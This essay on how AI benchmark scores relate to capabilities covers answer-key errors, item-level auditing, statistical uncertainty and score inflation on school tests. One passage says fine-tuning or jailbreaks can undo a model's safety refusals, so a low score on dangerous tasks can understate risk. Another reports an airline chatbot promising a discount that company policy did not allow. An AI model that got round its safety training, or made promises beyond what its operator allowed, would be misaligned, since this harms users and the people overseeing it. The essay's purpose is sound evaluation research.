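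For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" may be adding. If so, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so addition doesn't explain it. Researchers used a similar method to study BERT, an earlier language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three rules of thumb explained much of this success, including a tendency to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT did worse on examples written so that the rules gave the wrong answer.

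To evaluate a model by this definition, researchers give it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, and calculate the success rate on the rest. The model has the capability if the rate is high under at least one set of conditions.

The discarding step is the weakest part of the procedure. A model that is bad at addition may answer the same sum differently when the wording changes, and the test would then count its errors as non-attempts. A model that answered 40 out of 100 sums consistently and correctly but wavered on the other 60 would have a perfect record on the sums it "tried". Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to specify in advance what counts as trying, and they advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Evaluators would also need to publish the number of discarded outputs next to the success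 rate, or readers could think a very unreliable model is excellent at addition.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input is relevant, so the second half of their test can't be applied. No test of behaviour can separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, such as genuine understanding of language and a sufficiently fine sensitivity to word patterns. In such cases, they suggest examining the model's internal workings. They also accept that someone who had memorised every existing Ming vase could detect forgeries, so the complete table of sums would pass too. Their definition requires more than a high average on one set of questions, but less than Borsboom's causal attribute.

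### Why a low score proves less than a high one

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, evaluators can show that a model has a capability by finding one suitable set of conditions. To show that it lacks the capability, they would have to establish that no such set exists, and they can only try a few. Harding and Sharadin also attribute the capability to the model's core, the trained function that assigns a score to each possible next piece of text. A benchmark score depends on the settings and tools used with that core as well, so when one system fails, another built on the same core may still succeed.

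Invented figures show how much stronger a pass can be as evidence of capability than a fail is as evidence of incapability. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task. A capable model would fail the test 40% of the time because of a poor prompt or a missing tool, and an incapable one would pass 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 92%, while a fail raises the probability that it is incapable to only 70%.

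High scores have this advantage only if the test excludes shortcuts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for taking strong benchmark performance as a sign of broader generalization: developers must not have trained the model on the benchmark's data, and the model must have learned the concepts the benchmark is about. If leaked answers allowed half the incapable models to pass, a pass in the example would raise the probability that a model is capable to only 55%. Better prompts and tools make a fail stronger evidence that a model is incapable. If capable models failed only 5% of the time, and incapable ones still passed 5% of the time, a model that failed would be 95% likely to be incapable.

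A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability is relying on a low score. But a model that does badly on questions about designing toxic molecules may not know the answers, or it may have refused to give them. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, which makes the models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't change how often a model succeeds when it tries. RLHF alters the model relatively little, a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and users can get round it with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. An evaluator who marks refusals as wrong answers will therefore report a low score that is weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain. For some harms even an occasional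 success matters, so a low average can also be falsely reassuring.

To make a good case that a model lacks a capability, evaluators have to try hard to bring it out, using the best available prompts, worked examples and tools. Harding and Sharadin suggest also fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on the task. If a small amount of fine-tuning is enough, the capability was probably there already, and the computation required could indicate how hard it is to bring out. But no obvious point separates training that reveals a capability from training that teaches one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model that needs an hour of fine-tuning before it can describe a dangerous procedure could be counted as having the capability or lacking it, and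 the distinction matters little to anyone worried about people who are able to do that fine-tuning.

The definition has trouble with an imaginary model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could lead it to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin could add a requirement that some suitable action be practically available to the model, which for a text model means that the relevant outputs have a reasonable probability. With a perfect content filter, by contrast, the model keeps the ability and only the whole system lacks it, so a safety argument that relies on the filter fails if somebody obtains the model without it.

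Low scores still have some value in a safety argument. If a model fails a task after testers have used a stated set of tools, several weeks of prompt-writing and a given fine-tuning budget, the failure is useful evidence about what attackers with similar means could do. It doesn't show that the model cannot do the task, just as the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge didn't show that life outcomes are unpredictable.

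### General ability and purpose-built tests

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, that no finite dataset can represent general ability. Competitions on shared datasets had brought progress on tightly defined problems such as speech recognition and machine translation, but in their view researchers then wrongly extended the method to claims about general ability in vision and language. Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute to them the principle that "everything" can't be faithfully turned into a benchmark because only a well-specified task can.

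Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) build on this criticism in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* and argue that people should stop using general scores to decide whether to deploy a system. They point out that a studious scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam, though nobody thinks the answer key is intelligent. A task demonstrates an abstract capability only if it can't be solved without that capability, which may be impossible to prove. A company that wants to use a model for one job can avoid this problem, because it only needs to know whether the model does that job.

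Saxon and colleagues' main example is Air Canada, which had to honour a discount for bereaved travellers that its chatbot had promised but its policy did not allow. The chatbot presumably ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-3.5 had excellent results on a large set of general benchmarks. The mistake could count as a failure of rule-following or of common sense, depending on what the chatbot's instructions contained. Saxon and colleagues doubt that general scores for either ability would have predicted it, but a test written for airline customer service could have.

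Saxon and colleagues recommend tests that are constrained, meaning that people who know the job can state the rules a good system must follow. The tests should also generate new cases each time, so that models can't memorise them, and customers should be able to run them easily with their own models and rules. To test an airline's chatbot, a second language model could play a panicked stranded traveller, a child playing a prank or a customer determined to get a large discount. The evaluators would then check the chatbot's replies against the airline's written policy. Saxon and colleagues want a separate profession, which they call model metrology, to develop such tests, because academics gain more from a benchmark that becomes famous and companies gain more from one on which their product wins.

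Finiteness alone is a poor objection to general tests, because every test is finite, including purpose-built ones, whose simulated travellers may also differ from real ones. The forty-word vocabulary test would be about as precise for a dictionary of 200,000 words as for one of 20,000. Raji and colleagues have a stronger argument, which is that there is no complete list of everything a system might do, so nobody can draw tasks from it at random or say how much each kind should count. Suppose model A scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in law, and model B scores 70% and 80%. They tie at 75% if the subjects count equally, but if mathematics counts double, A scores 80% and B about 73%. Neither weighting is the correct one for general ability. School examinations avoid this problem because they have a syllabus, and their results support claims about that syllabus.

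This argument defeats the account of general capability as an average over all tasks, but it has less force against the other two accounts. A doctor can measure a patient's temperature with one thermometer, without sampling all the effects of a fever. Similarly, if a single attribute of language models caused their success on many kinds of task, a modest set of questions might measure it. Even without such an attribute, a general score might be worth keeping if it predicted results on new tasks. Correlation studies examine whether scores on different benchmarks are related closely enough to support either account. These relationships can't be inferred from the benchmarks' names. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that some benchmarks rank models more like benchmarks for a different concept than like others for the same concept.

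There is also a practical reason to keep general descriptions. Saxon and colleagues concede that trying to assess general capabilities meets a legitimate need. Harding and Sharadin note that most capabilities of interest have no benchmark, so people have to infer them from other results. Some capabilities, such as making scientific discoveries or writing beautiful poetry, may never have a good benchmark, because nobody can state in advance what would count as success.

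The reasonable compromise is to use a general score to choose which models to examine, and tests built for a particular job to decide whether to deploy a model for it. The general score should come with a list of the subjects it covers and the weight of each, and its users should record how well it has predicted results elsewhere.

### Choosing a theory before making the estimate

Even with a fixed set of questions and answers, two evaluators can arrive at different capabilities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should therefore say what they mean by capability before they estimate it. Most benchmark reports average the marks, which commits them to classical test theory whether or not anyone mentions it. In that theory an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

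φ = θ + ε

The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but wrong for language models, whose answers shift systematically with wording, settings and the preceding conversation. They add a term for the wording xᵢ of each question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

With only one wording per question, no analysis can separate the model's typical level (θ) from the effect of the chosen wordings (s). A model that averages 70% could have a typical level of 75% and be hurt by the wordings, or a typical level of 65% and be helped by them. A larger benchmark won't necessarily solve this, since the same authors tend to write all the questions in a similar style. Using several wordings of each question helps, but evaluators still have to assume that these wordings are typical of the ones people would naturally use.

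Other theories score test-takers differently. Item response theory, which test publishers use for many adaptive exams, gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b reflects the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates more able from less able test-takers, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Two models with equal accuracy can then get different ability estimates if they answered different items correctly. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. For example, the item 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills answers it correctly except for an occasional slip, and one who lacks either can succeed only by a guess or a shortcut. Bayesian networks, a fourth approach, also allow some skills to depend on others.

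Jo and Wilson applied all four to seven openly available language models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Averages and item response theory ranked the models in broadly the same order, but item response theory distinguished some models that averages couldn't, and with fewer questions. One model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at spotting whether a list contained a word from a given category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

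The two approaches based on skills disagreed more seriously. The tested models did badly at recommending films and judging causes. The cognitive diagnostic model could explain the poor film recommendations only by giving the tested models a low score for social reasoning. The Bayesian network included an additional skill, world knowledge, which could account for much of the poor performance, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher, even though both analyses used the same answers. Jo and Wilson drew up the skill lists themselves as a demonstration, so the study doesn't establish how good these models are at social reasoning, but it does show that an evaluator's assumptions can change the estimate.

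The disagreement also shows that fitting a model with a variable called "social reasoning" doesn't establish that such an attribute exists. In an earlier chapter, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and his co-authors argued that what it means for a test to measure something depends on the measurement theory one adopts. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, estimating a system's abilities from its pattern of successes and failures and from what each task demands. It doesn't treat variables extracted from correlations among many test-takers as capabilities.

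Jo and Wilson consider two objections to their demand for a theory. Engineers may want only a quick number that helps them improve the next version, and buyers may care whether a score predicts failures in use, regardless of what the score means. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but reply that such scores still rest on assumptions about which variation is noise, and that people later cite them in claims about general progress.

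A strict demand that theory come first would have ruled out the early thermometers, which were useful long before physicists could explain them. It is easier to defend the weaker demand that evaluators state in advance what a higher score is supposed to mean, so that they can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators start with that statement, then list the skills the tasks involve and the sources of variation they have averaged over or held fixed. Where feasible, they also add a second analysis under a different theory. If the same model scores higher in both analyses, a buyer can choose it without deciding which theory is right, but anyone claiming that the model is weak at social reasoning would need evidence for one theory's list of skills over the other's.

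## Reviews and audits: what the questions cover and whether they are scored correctly

Makers of school exams also decide in advance what a higher score should mean, and they record it in a test specification. The specification lists the topics, the kinds of thinking each topic calls for and the number of questions for each combination. For example, a science exam might have ten questions on forces, of which four ask for facts, three ask for an explanation and three set an unfamiliar problem. Writers draft the questions, and subject experts check that each one fits the specification and has a single right answer.

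Experts miss things, so developers also try the questions out. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*. The *Standards* call for a trial on a representative sample of people before the test is used, and developers then examine each question separately. Two of the measures they look at are difficulty, the share of test-takers who answer correctly (so a high value means an easy question), and discrimination, how much better strong test-takers do on the question than weak ones. If 90% of the strongest test-takers and 30% of the weakest get a question right, it separates them well. If only 40% of the strongest get it right but 60% of the weakest do, something is probably wrong with the question. Developers who reuse questions keep tracking these measures, because a question that suddenly becomes easy may have leaked.

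### One benchmark built from a specification

Schroeder and colleagues put their school-science benchmark through most of these steps, using language models for much of the work. Before the three judge models reviewed the questions, automatic filters removed near-duplicates and questions written above or below the pupils' reading level. The filters rejected 4,433 candidates for the middle-school benchmark alone, and the system replaced them. The judges disagreed on only 45 of the middle-school questions that passed the filters.

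In the trial run, nine models that anyone can download answered every question three times. The best model got 98% right on the first attempt on both the middle-school and the high-school benchmark. Schroeder and colleagues call a question trivial if at least 95% of the answers to it were correct. In several combinations of science area and question type, more than 90% of the questions were trivial. They couldn't tell whether the questions were too easy or whether school science is now easy for these models.

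An exam developer who wanted to rank the models would replace the trivial questions, because they don't help tell the models apart. But someone who wanted to know how much of the curriculum a model has mastered should keep them, because a benchmark without the easy parts of the curriculum no longer represents it. A developer therefore has to know what the score is for before deleting any questions.

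One member of the team, who had taught science for ten years, reviewed 240 of the questions. She found no wrong answers and judged that 236 matched their standards. One of the other four asked for the unit of frequency, although its standard concerned how a wave's amplitude relates to its energy. She found a more serious gap in the set as a whole. None of the questions included a diagram or asked the model to interpret data, although the standards expect pupils to do both. Checking questions one at a time can't reveal this gap, because each question can match its standard even when the set leaves out required skills.

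The screening was also flawed because one of its three judges, OSS 120b, was among the nine models tested. OSS 120b came first on both benchmarks. The screening removed questions on which it disagreed with the other judges, and it might have got some of those wrong. Its advantage is probably small, because few questions were removed for this reason.

### What the authors of 445 benchmarks report

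*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark papers document such choices. The review started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that didn't appear to present a new benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each one, they answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark is supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it is scored and what its authors claim.

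Usually one expert coded each paper, and a second helped to sort the answers into standard categories. To test how far the coding depended on the reader, two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of papers on which the two experts agreed and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than random answers would produce. The average over 30 questions was 0.52, which they describe as moderate, but the values for individual questions varied enormously.

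| What the experts recorded | Share of papers | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested (among papers with one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| Takes all its tasks from convenient existing datasets | 12.3% | 0.12 |
| Reuses data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% | 0.56 |
| Uses human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% | 0.56 |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 0.61 |
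| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% | not given |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 0.31 |

The two experts agreed 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defines what it measures, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the 78.2% figure is not very informative. The share of contested definitions is also uncertain, because the main text gives 47.8% but the counts in the appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) make it about 53%. It is safer to say that many definitions are contested than to quote either number. The low figure for statistical tests seems more reliable, because a reader can look for a test or a margin of error in the paper.

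Choosing tasks because they are easy to obtain is called convenience sampling. Besides the 12.3% of papers that relied on it entirely, others used it in part, though Bean and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the total is 27% or about 39%. They illustrate the harm with AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple for human contestants, so a benchmark made of them can't show how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

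The experts judged that the claims in about 96% of the papers stayed within the paper's own definition of what it measured, and they agreed well on this question (0.85). If they are right, benchmark developers seldom overstate their results by their own standards, and much of the overstatement may come later, when other people quote the scores.

These findings don't establish how good the benchmarks are, because the experts coded what the papers reported and did not answer the questions or check the answer keys. A team may have tested its items carefully but left this out of a short conference paper. A benchmark may also define its subject well and still have a key in which a tenth of the answers are wrong. The review counts each benchmark once, however widely it is used, and leaves out those published at other venues, such as GPQA, and those that companies released without peer review.

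A review of benchmark papers can miss errors in the benchmarks themselves, as Bean and colleagues' own worked example shows. They assess GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid benchmark of such problems, though not of "logical reasoning" at large. They note with approval that people checked the items before release, but later audits found faulty answers in GSM8K, some of which other benchmarks had copied.

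### Errors in the answer key

Finding such faults requires working through the questions again. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and estimated that 6.49% of its labels were wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, reported in 2025 that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers then had experts review a sample in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Specialists may disagree about the right answer to questions at the edge of a science, so part of the dispute is about the questions themselves rather than careless marking.

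FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, needed larger corrections. Epoch AI, which maintains it, published a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores from before and after the correction therefore come from different tests with the same name.

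Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a real software fault, and automatic tests check whether the repair works, but not whether a programmer would accept the code. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked these problems because models often failed them, so that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 problems it didn't cover may also have flaws.

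Errors of this kind do the most damage to the best models. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, and that the key is wrong on five of them. A model that knows the true answer to one of the five loses the mark. A model that doesn't know it may pick the wrongly keyed option by luck and gain one. If p is the share of questions to which the model gives the true answer, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, its expected score is

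0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)/3

| True accuracy | Expected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 48.3% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 85.7% | 4.3 |
| 98% | 93.1% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |

When a model is near the top of the scale, the five points it loses to wrong answer keys make up most of its recorded errors. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has about seven answers in 100 marked wrong, five of them because of bad keys. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, bad keys account for only two or three of about 52. They also make good models harder to tell apart. A model at 98% makes half as many real mistakes as one at 96%, but their expected scores are 93.1% and 91.3%, which makes them look much more alike.

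Errors in the answer key can reverse a ranking. If the key to a 100-question test has five wrong answers, a model that has learned those five and answers 96% of the other questions correctly would score 96.2%. A model that makes no mistakes would score 95%.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Rechecking every question by hand is slow, and for graduate-level questions it requires scarce experts. Exam publishers find suspect questions faster by comparing the results on each question with scores on the rest of the test. People who do well on the rest of the test should get a sound question right more often than people who do badly. If they are marked wrong more often instead, most likely they gave the right answer and the key is wrong. Someone who doesn't know the subject can spot this pattern in a table of results, but an expert has to confirm the error.

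If two questions measure the same ability, models that succeed on one should tend to succeed on the other. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four faults that disturb this pattern: a wrong key, faulty grading, an ambiguous question, and a question that requires a skill the test isn't meant to measure. For each pair of questions, they calculate how much of the variation in one question's results a rising relationship with the other could explain, and make the figure negative if the two tend to move in opposite directions. They average these figures for each question and send the questions with the lowest averages to a reviewer first. On three AI benchmarks and two tests of people, this ordering brought known bad questions to the top as well as or better than the established statistics they compared it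 with.

The largest of these audits covers 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models and estimated each model's overall ability with item response theory. They then fitted two curves to the results on each question. One assumed that the strongest possible model would always match the key, and the other that it would never do so. They flagged a question if

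Δℓ = ℓ(never) − ℓ(always) > 0

where ℓ measures how well a curve fits the answers. After they had removed questions that could not inform the fit, such as those that every model answered in the same way, this test flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164.

Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. Most of the useful information appears to come from strong models' disagreement with the key, so a benchmark's owner could begin with that count.

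Some errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark. Four of the seven benchmarks ask which of several replies is better. In one such item, about business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An automatic judge had preferred that reply because it was long. Other errors, including some from GSM8K, had carried over unchanged from one benchmark to the next. Still other items had no defensible answer. A separate filter caught one that asks "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", where both replies refuse to help with domestic violence.

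Land and Bikel could not have people check 20,000 questions, so they used a language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which answer keys were wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. The 95% figure is therefore somewhat circular, because it depends on one strong model agreeing with other strong models that the keys were wrong. Leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the calculation barely changed the ranking, but that check would not detect an error shared by all the strong models.

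The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the data. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to check the answer keys for these six, and treated them as correct because both expert checkers had agreed with them. On these questions, the weaker models seemed to guess, while the stronger ones chose the same plausible alternative to the keyed answer. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a correct key if one of the wrong options tempted only those who knew the subject fairly well. The best models now miss so few Diamond questions that having a chemist or biologist settle these six could change how we interpret the highest scores.

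Using such statistics to delete questions automatically can also narrow what a benchmark covers, because they flag questions whose results differ from those on the rest of the test. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has ninety-five algebra questions and five on geometry. If the models that are good at algebra are poor at geometry, the five geometry questions will look faulty, and removing them will make the benchmark more consistent but leave it covering less mathematics. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its answer.

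Wrong answer keys can also show which models have learned a benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers train to score replies as people would. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's answers in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind, but its results alone aren't enough to tell which.

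### What makes MMLU questions hard

Answer patterns can also help show what a benchmark measures. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, conclude that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts, not reasoning. They used the answers of 1,000 downloadable models to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in the test set. They then examined which features of a question's wording predict its difficulty, such as the number of logical steps, the rarity of its words and the number of people, places or other things it names. They compared the 3,153 questions that MMLU's designers class as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with the other 10,889. If reasoning makes the STEM questions hard and obscure facts make the others hard, different features should predict difficulty in each group.

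All nine features together explained only 3.6% of the differences in difficulty, and even a language model that read the complete question and its options explained only about 13%. After Paquin and Jain accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject, only one feature had a clearly different relationship with difficulty in the two groups. STEM questions were harder when they mentioned more named things, and the other questions were not. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add conditions to a scientific problem but serve as memory cues elsewhere. That is possible, but the study measured only wording and difficulty, not how any model used the names.

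Two other results are evidence against a sharp division between recall and reasoning. The models' estimated abilities on the two groups of questions correlate at 0.965, so a model that is good at one group is nearly always good at the other. The groups also don't match the two kinds of thinking. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of memorised facts, while formal logic tests reasoning but doesn't count as STEM.

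Paquin and Jain also warn that a buyer who chose a model for scientific work by its overall score would choose badly 22% of the time, because eleven of the fifty models with the highest overall scores are not among the best fifty on the STEM questions. They then replaced the STEM questions with other sets of the same size. With random sets of questions, 14% of the models dropped out of the top fifty, and with random sets of whole subjects, 22% did, the same share as with STEM. Any small part of MMLU will rank models a little differently from the whole, and the STEM part is not unusual in this respect.

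The study shows that the total score leans towards subjects outside STEM, if only because they supply 78% of the questions. Paquin and Jain recommend publishing separate results alongside the total, which is sensible even if their account of recall and reasoning is wrong. A buyer interested in scientific work can then look at the science score.

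## Repeat tests: do scores hold up on new questions

A score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test, even when every question is sound. Models ranked a little differently on Paquin and Jain's random sets of MMLU questions, for example. The direct way to learn how much the choice of questions matters is to write new ones of the same kind and test again. School testers have long done this, and several teams have done it with AI models since 2019. A second score may be lower by chance, because the test-taker had seen the old questions or practised their format, or because the new questions are harder.

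### How far luck can move a score

If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of a score on n of them is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers. For a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, this gives the familiar 2.1 percentage points. Roughly 95% of random samples produce a score within two standard errors of the true value, hence the range of 86% to 94%. Because n is under a square root, halving that range would take four times as many questions.

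Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate ranges suggest. Suppose model A gets 178 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 174, a difference of two percentage points. If they had taken different sets of questions, the standard error of that difference would be 3.2 points. On a shared set, easy questions raise both scores, so the difference depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on eight and B alone on four, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, which is still too large to conclude that A is better.

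*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is report AI 800-3 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. Keller and colleagues point out that people use one percentage to answer two questions. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to them. A model that always gets the same 178 Diamond questions right has a benchmark accuracy of 90% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy could still be 87% or 93%.

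Most models are less consistent than that and may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Call the average variance between attempts at the same question w, and the variance between questions in the model's chance of success b. With k attempts at each of n questions, the standard errors are

SE(benchmark) = √(w/(kn))

SE(generalized) = √((b + w/k)/n)

The table uses invented values for a model that averages 90% on 198 questions, with b = 0.06 and w = 0.03.

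| Attempts per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 1.7 points |

With one attempt per question, the familiar formula estimates the error correctly for generalized accuracy but overestimates it for benchmark accuracy. Asking the same questions again helps, but after a few repetitions only new questions would make the estimate of generalized accuracy much more precise.

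Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult language tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. They analysed the answers with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a population. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, this method produced much the same accuracy figures as simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed reliably in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions) but not in generalized accuracy (accuracy across the wider population of questions), so the results don't establish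 which model would do better on a new set.

The analysis also showed that scores on two tasks can have the same average but vary in different ways. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In one, the models solved word problems about small tables, and in the other they judged whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more from question to question. On the arguments, results varied less between questions and more between attempts. A new set of table problems could therefore change the scores more than a new set of arguments would.

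On Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels predicted the models' results only weakly. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty for people too. Either way, someone writing a second version of Diamond can't rely on such labels to make it equally hard for models.

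### Questions that nobody drew at random

All these calculations assume a random draw, but nobody drew Diamond's questions from a list. Specialists wrote them, and a filter selected which to keep. Many other benchmarks use whatever exams or datasets were easy to obtain. The population behind such a benchmark is the imaginary set of questions that the same people might have written on another day and passed through the same filter.

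The standard error measures only the chance variation from drawing questions from that imaginary population. It doesn't measure the difference between those questions and the ones a reader cares about, and adding questions of the same kind doesn't reduce that difference. An examiner who tests a pupil on 4,000 rare words will have a very precise estimate of how many rare words the pupil knows, but a poor estimate of the pupil's overall vocabulary.

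Related questions also make the formula too optimistic. If the questions come in groups of m, and results within a group correlate at ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. If Diamond's writers had each contributed three questions with a correlation of 0.2, the 198 questions would be worth about 141, and the standard error would rise from 2.1 to 2.5 points. There is evidence that real benchmark questions are related in this way. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They tried six ways of explaining the pattern of answers by underlying abilities, and under every one of them the results on some questions remained related to each other. The models were not independent either, because many were slightly altered or merged versions of a few originals.

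New questions can reveal errors that no formula applied to the old ones would show. The clearest early evidence came from a school district.

### A school district changes its test

In testing, a parallel form is a second test with new items written to the same specification as the first. If a pupil's score reflects knowledge of the subject, it should be about the same on either form, and fairly similar on a different test of the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked this in a large, poor urban district in the United States, where the authorities published each school's results and people thought the tests had serious consequences. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

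The scores are in grade equivalents, which express performance as a year and month of schooling. The average American pupil scores 3.7 in the spring of third grade. The figures are for the median school.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | not given | 3.6 | 3.4 |

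In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered within three years as everyone got used to the new one. On the old test, which the schools no longer prepared for, the pupils of 1990 scored four months below those of 1986, even though the published scores had been rising. The old test's national averages were also seven years older than the new test's. After an adjustment for this, the pupils of 1990 scored about six months higher on the new test than on the old. Koretz and colleagues conclude that teachers had concentrated on material specific to whichever test was in use.

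This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in what they are supposed to measure. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* says inflated scores do not reflect what pupils know and do not carry over to other tests. The pupils in the district may well have learned some mathematics between 1987 and 1990, but the gain on the new test overstated how much they had learned.

Some of the first drop occurred because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. A change in the schools' population is less likely to explain the later results. Schools where the share of minority pupils rose tended to lose more ground on the old test, but on average that share had hardly changed.

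Koretz and colleagues also gave some pupils a parallel form of the new test a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two forms were within one month or two percentile points of each other in every subject, so pupils had probably not memorised particular questions. The similar scores also suggest that pupils tried about as hard on the unofficial test, although a second round of practice could have masked lower effort. A different group took a test that covered the same content as the official one but included open-ended questions. The researchers had adjusted its scale in two other districts so that its harder format wouldn't count against the pupils. Mathematics scores were still seven months lower.

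Together, these results show that a parallel form, with new questions in the same style, identifies pupils who have memorised the old questions but not pupils whose teachers have spent the year on that style of question. The district's scores held up on the parallel form but fell on a test of the same content in a different format.

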